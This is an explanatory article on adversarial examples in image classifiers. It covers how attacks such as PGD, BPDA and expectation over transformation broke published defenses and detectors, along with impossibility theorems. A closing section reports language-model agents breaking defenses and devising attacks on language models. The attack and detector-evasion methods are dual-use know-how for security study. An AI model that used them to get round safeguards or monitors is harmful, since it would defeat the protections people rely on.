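# Adversarial robustness as a test case for claims of intractability: broken defenses, impossibility theorems and what each showed

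## Adversarial examples and two ways to argue that a problem cannot be solved

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Since 2013 researchers have published thousands of papers on the problem. Many propose defenses, most of which other researchers have broken, usually quickly. A smaller body of work consists of theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Both the broken defenses and the theorems suggest that the problem cannot be solved, but for very different reasons.

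Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many of the defenses, gives an example in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier that was then state of the art correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat, with 88% confidence. Carlini then shows the same photograph with a small change to its pixels. The two pictures are essentially indistinguishable to a person, but the classifier labels the second one guacamole, with 99% confidence.

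The search for adversarial examples is interesting for what it reveals about worst cases, even though, as Carlini admits, nobody has a motive to pass cats off as guacamole. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails, since a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it at once.

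### How an attack finds the change

A neural network's answers depend on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent measures how wrong the network's answer is (the loss), works out which direction of change in each parameter would raise the loss, and nudges the parameter the other way. An attacker runs nearly the same computation, but holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

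The standard testing ground is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. In the most common version of the problem the attacker may move every one of these numbers by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 8/255, or about 0.03. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's parameters, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

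maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single number in the image. Trying every possibility is hopeless. Each number has up to 17 permitted values, so there are up to 17^3072 candidate images, a count with 3,780 digits. Attackers climb the loss step by step instead. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. One step looks like this:

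xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to find whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign and moves every number by the same small amount α. The projection Π then resets any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel's red value is 100 in the original photograph and may range from 92 to 108. With α = 2, the value Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the first step changes the red value to 102 or 98. If a later step would take it to 110, the projection resets it to 108.

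This kind of hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak, and a neural network's loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that a rare, much higher peak could still exist.

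Two groups developed the idea independently in 2013, though others had fooled linear spam filters with altered emails as early as 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks that they had trained separately on different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, approached the problem from computer security. Their method was similar to the later PGD, taking a gradient step and then projecting the result back to within a maximum distance of the original.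 They tried it on handwritten digits and then on detectors of malicious PDF files, which it evaded easily.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an arithmetic explanation for why such small changes do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n numbers by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by only about 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them, and supported this with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which fooled a wide range of models.

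In experiments, chosen changes reduce accuracy much more than random ones. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove accuracy to zero with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

### Threat models and the measurement of robustness

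A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of what the classifier is robust against. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals (to cause any wrong answer or a particular one), capabilities and knowledge.

The main limit on the attacker's capabilities is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed. What ε means depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number, as in the running example. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance over all the numbers. An attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on all 3,072 numbers changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, 0.5, but an attacker could use all of it to change one number by half its range.

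Whether the problem is worth posing depends on the size of ε. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform gray square, which neither a person nor a machine can classify. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, therefore uses values of ε small enough that the true label should stay the same.

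These budgets describe real attackers poorly. Someone trying to get malware past a filter does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues defend the simplified problem by arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though withstanding the small changes does not guarantee that it will withstand the others.

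The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the model completely, including its parameters. Security engineers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, and defenses that depend on concealment tend not to last. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has also studied the particular defense and designed the attack to beat it. Slowing the attacker's search does not count as a defense either. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that if finding adversarial examples takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second is no more robust than the first.

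Once the threat model is fixed, two numbers describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue at a budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model, built without regard to attacks, has 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model is therefore about six points less accurate on unaltered images, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about eighteen more images in every hundred.

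That definition covers only the attacks anyone has tried. The ideal measure is the share of images for which no permitted change works, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. An attack gives only an upper bound on this share. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples generated against it as it learned (adversarial training). Its accuracy fell from 56.1% against the one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, as the search improved.

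Certified robustness is a lower bound on a model's true robustness. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given image, so no future attack within that budget can push accuracy below the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often understate a model's robustness badly, especially if its designers did not train it with certification in mind. Most published defenses have come with no certificate, and the evidence for them was that the attacks tried against them had failed.

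### Track records and theorems

Someone who doubts that robust classifiers are possible can point to the record of failed attempts. Carlini does this in a talk, saying that more than nine thousand papers in ten years have made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. Repeated failure of this kind is track-record evidence that a problem is very hard or unsolvable. Its strength depends on how good the attempts were and how much they differed, since a hundred defenses that share one mistake are closer to one attempt than to a hundred.

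The alternative is structural evidence, which is an argument, usually a theorem, that the form of the problem rules out some kind of solution. Unlike a record of failures, a theorem also covers methods nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only where its assumptions hold, and it rules out only the kind of solution it specifies. For example, a proof about points spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube may or may not apply to photographs.

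The US standards agency NIST (2025) covers both kinds of argument in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes a history of defenses that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and notes that impossibility results limiting widely used defenses have begun to appear.

### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who call adversarial robustness intractable may have any of three claims in mind:

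- No solution exists: no classifier whatever reaches the desired robust accuracy at the given budget.
- A solution exists, but nobody can find it (or run it) at feasible cost.
- The methods tried so far do not work.

The distinctions are slightly regrouped from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018). *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers "just have not found the right algorithm yet".

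People seem to be robust classifiers of images, which is good but not conclusive evidence against the first claim, since people under time pressure do fall for some adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues add the mathematical point that a large enough neural network can approximate any function, including one that resists small changes to its input. This means that a network could represent a robust classifier, if one exists, but not that training would find it.

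The second claim describes a real possibility. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built an example from cryptography. A pseudo-random generator stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no fast algorithm can tell from true randomness. The task is to tell the generator's strings from truly random ones. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a classifier with unlimited time could check whether a given string lies near one of them, and would almost always be right even after an attacker had changed a good part of it. No fast classifier can do better than guessing. In a second version of the task, a secret key makes the strings easy to tell apart. A fast and robust classifier then exists, but learning it from examples in reasonable time would break a standard cryptographic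 assumption. The obstacle here is computing time, and the earlier paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn gives reason to think that data is seldom the obstacle: under fairly mild conditions, if a robust classifier exists, a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, given unlimited computing time. These artificial tasks prove that a problem can be intractable in the second sense, but they don't settle whether recognizing photographs is such a problem.

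A track record directly supports only the third claim, and a toy problem shows how much that claim can differ from the first. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn discuss an experiment in which neural networks had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. State-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points. Yet a robust classifier is trivial to write, since it only has to measure the distance from the center. Someone who had seen only the failed networks might have concluded that the task was impossible.

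In the abstract of *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) moved from the third claim to the first. They noted that new attacks had quickly broken a series of defenses, and wrote that this lack of success led them to ask whether adversarial examples are unavoidable. The most recent failures they cited were a group of defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018. This history motivated their theorems, but the proofs do not depend on it.

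## The defenses published at ICLR 2018

Defensive distillation, an early defense, looked very strong when it appeared. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training one network in the usual way, then training a second on the first one's probabilities (such as 80% a seven, 20% a one) instead of plain labels. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. During training, Papernot and colleagues divided the scores by a large constant before the conversion, but they left the division out once the network was in use. On one network, the defense cut an existing attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

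Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradient nearly vanishes. The existing attack used the raw scores instead, but their inflated size made it choose the wrong pixels. Carlini and Wagner restored the division when computing the gradient, made two other minor changes, and fooled the network on 96.4% of images by altering under 5% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation had provided no security. The stronger attacks introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

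Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Two of the detectors used networks trained to recognize altered images, and caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about them. An attacker who did know could treat the classifier and detector as one network with an extra class, "adversarial", and attack that network. This worked every time, with changes only about 10% larger. The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. They then rewrote their loss function and succeeded 98% of the time,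 although on CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than usual, still too small for a person to see.

### Nine defenses and their re-evaluation

By 2018 it was standard practice to test a defense against iterative attacks such as PGD, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. The selection excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers with no access to the model. It included one method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not intended as a defense.

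This selection rule kept the attackers from picking easy targets. Reviewers had accepted all nine papers. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credits the defenders with a serious effort to test their defenses and estimates that evaluation took up about half the space in most of the papers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also kept to each paper's own threat model, so a break meant that the published claim was wrong.

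Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine defenses relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defenses deny the attacker a usable gradient but do not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table gives robust accuracy before and after their attacks for five of the defenses.

| Defense | Images | Perturbation budget | Designers' figure | After re-evaluation |
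|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 79% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1% of the image's own length | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | ℓ2, 0.005 per pixel | 96% | 55% |

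A budget of 0.031 is the familiar 8/255, rounded. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

To get a gradient, an attacker runs the image forward through the network, then works backward from the loss, multiplying the rates at which each layer's output changes with its input. If that rate is missing or useless at any stage, this calculation won't give a usable gradient.

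**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the defense is not smooth. An example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, so a change that small leaves the encoding the same, and the gradient is zero. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported that this defense raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79.16%.

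Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's solution was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. For thermometer encoding, they replaced the jumps from 0 to 1 with ramps. The encoding without adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy against its designers' own attack. BPDA reduced that to 1% with perturbations limited to half the size.

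**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defense, random resizing and padding, enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a gradient computed for one may be useless for attacking another. The designers tried attacking a small fixed set of combinations at once, but dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible".

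The remedy is expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws a few combinations at random instead of going through them all, averages their gradients and moves in the average direction. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the altered image wrong ten times out of ten.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying an input. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, and if each stage doubles it, the gradient becomes too large to use. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both run such a computation, adjusting an image over many steps to make it resemble the training data.

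Here the attacker can search over different variables, a technique called reparameterization. If g is the clean-up procedure and some function h produces only images that g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can adjust z instead of the pixels and needs a gradient only through h and the classifier. In Defense-GAN, the obvious candidate for h is the defense's own generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To clean up an image, the defense looks for the z whose picture is nearest to it and classifies that picture instead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the generator could produce adversarial examples close to every digit they tried.

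A perfect clean-up would have left these pictures untouched, and the defense would have had 0% accuracy. The real one searched imperfectly and shifted them slightly, which often undid the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fell back on BPDA, which had worked on PixelDefend, but it only partially broke Defense-GAN, reducing accuracy to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues completed the break in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They also searched over z, but added random noise to each candidate picture so that the wrong answer would survive a small shift. Accuracy fell to 3% at the same budget, which showed that the apparent remaining robustness was a side effect of the defense's imprecise search.

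### One defense step by step

The input transformations in the table come from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* by Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), who tried five ways of altering a photograph before classification: cropping and rescaling, rounding the colors, JPEG compression, rebuilding the picture from patches of other photographs, and total variance minimization. Total variance minimization is a good example because it is both random and hard to differentiate.

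The defense first discards about half of the image's values at random. It then constructs the smoothest image that still fits the values it kept. Write x for the incoming image, z for the reconstruction, and M for a random pattern of ones (keep) and zeros (discard). The defense solves:

minimize ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z) over all images z

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the first term measures how far z differs from x at the values kept. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Adversarial changes tend to be small and fine-grained, so smoothing removes much of them but preserves the shape of a dog or a truck. The network, which Guo and colleagues had trained on such reconstructions, then classifies z.

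A standard attack computes its change to the image from the network alone, ignoring the reconstruction. Guo and colleagues tested four such attacks in a setting they called gray-box, where the attacker knew the network and its parameters but not that a transformation came first. With changes of about 6% of the image's length, the network still correctly classified 31% to 48% of the altered photographs, depending on the attack, compared with 66% of unaltered ones. An attacker who knows about the defense has difficulty accounting for it, because the reconstruction is the result of a minimization, with no simple formula to differentiate, and comes out differently each time.

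Guo and colleagues saw both obstacles as strengths and recommended that defenses be non-differentiable and random. They considered it a weakness of adversarial training that the trained network remains differentiable, which leaves it open to ordinary attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack combines BPDA with expectation over transformation:

1. The attacker draws several random patterns and runs the real reconstruction on the current image with each, obtaining z₁, z₂, … zₖ.
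2. The attacker feeds each reconstruction to the network and computes the gradient of the loss there. This is easy, since the network itself is smooth.
3. The attacker averages these gradients and applies the result to the original image, as if the reconstruction had changed nothing.
4. The attacker moves the image a little in that direction, keeps the total change small, and starts again.

In symbols, the gradient that the attacker cannot compute gives way to one that the attacker can:

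∇ₓ E[ L(θ, g(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇L(θ, zᵢ, y)

Here g is the random reconstruction and E is the average over its random choices. The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. The designers could hardly have avoided this, because a transformation that changed the photograph much more would also have stopped the network from recognizing it. Each step is slightly wrong, but after many steps the attack still produces an image that the network misclassifies. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it made the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer every time, and accuracy under the strongest of the five transformations fell to 0%. The attack used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

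### A failure of measurement

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind reached similar conclusions at the same time with different attacks, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case error and the error found by the attack. To measure it, they used an attack that needs no gradient. It nudges every pixel value up or down at random, compares the loss with that of the opposite nudge, and averages over many comparisons. The attack cut the accuracy of their version of PixelDefend from 75% to about 10%, and that of a network protected by JPEG compression from 15% to zero.

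The winning defense in one competition used a second network to clean images before classification. Its designers' "white-box" test had used adversarial examples computed for the classifier alone, and in Uesato and colleagues' replication, accuracy under that test was 75%. Running ordinary PGD through both networks together was enough to reduce it to 0%.

The seven broken ICLR defenses had therefore made adversarial examples harder to find without making them much rarer. The immediate error was in measurement, because the designers took an attack's failure as a sign that the model was robust.

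Some of the published results already contained signs of this, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several. A white-box attack, which has full access to the network, will do at least as well as an attack without that access if it is working properly. It will also always succeed when the size of the change is unlimited, since it can replace the picture altogether. But adversarial examples made for a different network had cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%. Defense-GAN's designers had allowed changes of any size, and their attack still fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.

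Attackers can also make measurement errors. Stochastic activation pruning, another of the seven, switches off neurons at random and averages the network's answers over many runs. Carlini's re-implementation for the 2018 paper left out the averaging, so Carlini had to weaken the pruning to keep the network accurate. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the original attack mostly failed on the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the intended wrong answer less than half the time. Examples computed for the unprotected network succeeded 70% of the time, which again pointed to a masked gradient. Dhillon, the defense's lead author, and Carlini then ran the pruned network forward and took gradients from the unpruned one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 paper had correctly judged the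 defense broken, but its evidence was wrong and stood uncorrected for two years. The error was found only because both sides had released their code.

The seven failures are weaker evidence that robustness is unattainable than their number suggests. The defenses used varied ideas, but all seven depended on the same effect, so their failures were far from independent and count mainly against methods that rely on it.

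In his talk, Carlini says that cryptographers may design a cipher so that an attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and call it broken if somebody achieves 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defense that holds half the time counts as good, and it is broken when the attack always succeeds. He compares the field to cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon gave it mathematical foundations. All the failures on record come from this early stage, so they are weak evidence about what a mature field could do.

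Two of the nine defenses did not fail in this way. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept about 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The other was a variant called cascade adversarial training, whose designers had tested it with a strong iterative attack and claimed only 16% at half that budget. Neither hides the gradient. Against an adversarially trained network, Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so PGD seems to have found nearly all the vulnerable ones. Adding an obfuscating defense to adversarial training did not help. PixelDefend gave no extra robustness, and thermometer encoding lowered accuracy to 30% because its designers had trained the network against their own weaker attack.

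A 2020 study retested thirteen newer defenses. If poor measurement had been the only problem with the earlier ones, these should have done better, since their designers could now read how to attack their own work.

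## The thirteen defenses retested in 2020 and the breaks since

The thirteen newer defenses did no better, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost no designers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counts only three of the thirteen papers without such a test. The other ten groups had tried one and wrongly concluded that their defense held.

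Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had appeared at one of three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). When two defenses seemed to rest on the same idea, they chose only one. They reported on every defense they chose, which matters because a team could also report thirteen successes after attacking thirty defenses and leaving out the failures. For twelve of the defenses, the designers agreed that the attacks worked. The thirteenth defense's designers did not reply.

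### How three of the thirteen failed

One of the defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are strongest, so the loss jumps abruptly and the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. The designers intended this to defeat attacks that follow gradients. They reported that the defense, combined with adversarial training, kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step of their attack, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps nearly half, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

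Another defense, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the network's scores change. Its designers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images, and they reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The test does detect the standard attacks, for opposite reasons. An attack designed to make the smallest possible change stops just past the border between two classes, where noise can easily change the answer back. PGD goes far past the border and makes the network implausibly confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, although it still raised false alarms on some ordinary photographs.

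The third example is based on error-correcting codes. Several networks each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, and each class has its own pattern of answers, so a few wrong answers should not change the result. The designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Their code contained a series of operations that nearly cancel out in exact arithmetic but made the computed gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, changed the loss function, and brought accuracy below 20%. They then brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points.

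A graph in the original paper was already a warning sign, because it showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture gray. The designers had cited it as evidence that their defense did not hide its gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but they found that no single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini complains that the defenses failed in basically the same way as those of 2018, mostly because they made gradient descent difficult. These observations are compatible because obfuscated gradients can arise in many parts of a defense, and an attacker has to find the right part before repairing the gradient. This helps explain why so many designers missed the flaw in their own work. Because most of them shared a cause, the thirteen failures, like the seven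 of 2018, were not independent. Tramèr and colleagues showed only that the published evidence for these techniques was inadequate, and left open whether some version of them might improve robustness.

### Reviewers and incentives

Carlini gives three causes for the poor evaluations. First, evaluating a defense is difficult, especially for machine learning researchers with no practice in thinking like an attacker. Second, expert reviewers are scarce. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred defenses at a time, so a few flawed ones were likely to reach reviewers who could not spot the flaw. Third, designers gain nothing by breaking their own work, because someone who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely publish.

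Carlini does not accuse anyone of deliberately doing a bad evaluation. But a good one takes time, and at best it confirms what the defense's designer already believes.

Conferences also selected a sample of papers that was worse than the field's work as a whole. According to Carlini, reviewers wanted high accuracy under every threat model and rejected good papers that claimed protection only against a more limited attacker. Reviewers who favor high reported accuracy and cannot recognize a weak attack will tend to accept the defenses with the worst evaluations.

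### A honeypot and a one-line change

Later in 2020 Carlini recorded one of these attacks from beginning to end. The target was a honeypot defense, whose designers train the network to give a predictable wrong answer when a certain pattern is added to any image. An ordinary attack tends to exploit this planted weakness, so its adversarial examples produce activity inside the network similar to that produced by images containing the pattern. The defense rejects any input that produces such activity.

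The designers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their detector scored at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first tried to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once by maximizing a weighted combination of the two aims. This lowered the AUC to 0.46. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

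When the image already fooled the classifier, an improved attack changed it to evade the detector. Otherwise, the attack changed it to fool the classifier, moving only in directions that did not make the image easier to detect. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector rated almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than an ordinary one.

The recording lasts two and a half hours, from the first look at the code to the final break, and Carlini says the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long. The designers responded by adding more randomness and layers to the defense. Carlini did not test the amended version, so the break applies only to the original. He also thought that when plain gradient descent is enough to defeat a defense, there are few general lessons to learn "other than that one particular idea does not work".

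Four years later, Sabre, a defense that filters an image before classifying it, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at the usual budget of 8/255.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the result to a mistake in the test code. The filter was differentiable, but the designers had wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a poor approximation. Carlini changed the one line responsible, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

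The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change:

- The first revision rounded the pixel values, using a smoothed form of rounding whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini put BPDA back, this time where it was needed, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
- The next rounded without any smoothing, so the gradient was zero and accuracy under attack appeared to be 90%. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the test. Accuracy was 0%.
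- The last removed the rounding, and PGD now *raised* accuracy to 100%. Carlini inserted a minus sign to make the attack step the other way, and accuracy fell to 4%, worse than guessing.

The original paper again contained visible warnings. On recordings of spoken commands, the model was about twelve points more accurate under a twenty-step attack than with no attack. The designers replied that Sabre also removes noise already in the recordings. They also reported 92.66% accuracy even at a budget of 0.5. They accepted that adversarial examples must exist at that budget but answered that a given attack might not find them. That is true, but then the reported accuracy shows only how often the attack failed to find them.

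Their reply also showed that they took an "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered designing an attack specifically against Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answered that if resisting a fixed set of attacks were enough, hundreds of papers would already have succeeded.

### Language models as attackers

If breaking a defense takes an expert a few hours, a language model might learn to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this. An agent (a language model that can run code and react to the results) receives a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it alters the images within the budget so that the defense's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from published research,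 and 24 more that Google researchers had rewritten as exercises for students.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of the defenses in research code. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. The combined agents broke 87% of the student exercises.

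The 63% of research defenses that survived were not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent ran only 31 of the 51 in a form it could attack, and obtained a gradient for 22. No model broke any of the sixteen defenses written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain, a problem that would not stop a patient human. The benchmark's designers also warn that a successful attack on their version of a defense does not prove that the original is broken, since they may have simplified it or used poor settings.

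These scores are for models from 2025. By March 2026, agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods, according to *Claudini* (2026). The 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks no longer looks reliable.

### What the record samples

Most of the nine thousand papers that Carlini cites in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* do not propose a defense, so they should not be read as nine thousand failed attempts. To assemble their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers, nearly all those posted to a large online archive over ten years, and counted how many remained after each filter.

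| Filter | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Possibly about adversarial examples | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defense | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defense, with public code, and distinct from the others | 211 |
| Code that the researchers could get to run | 46 |

The step from 1,652 to 211 removed papers without code, false positives and near-duplicates. For example, dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training whose differences matter to someone training a network but not to someone attacking it. The same researchers count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652 possible attempts. Most of the others have not been publicly refuted, but this is not evidence that they work, because researchers get little credit for breaking a single defense.

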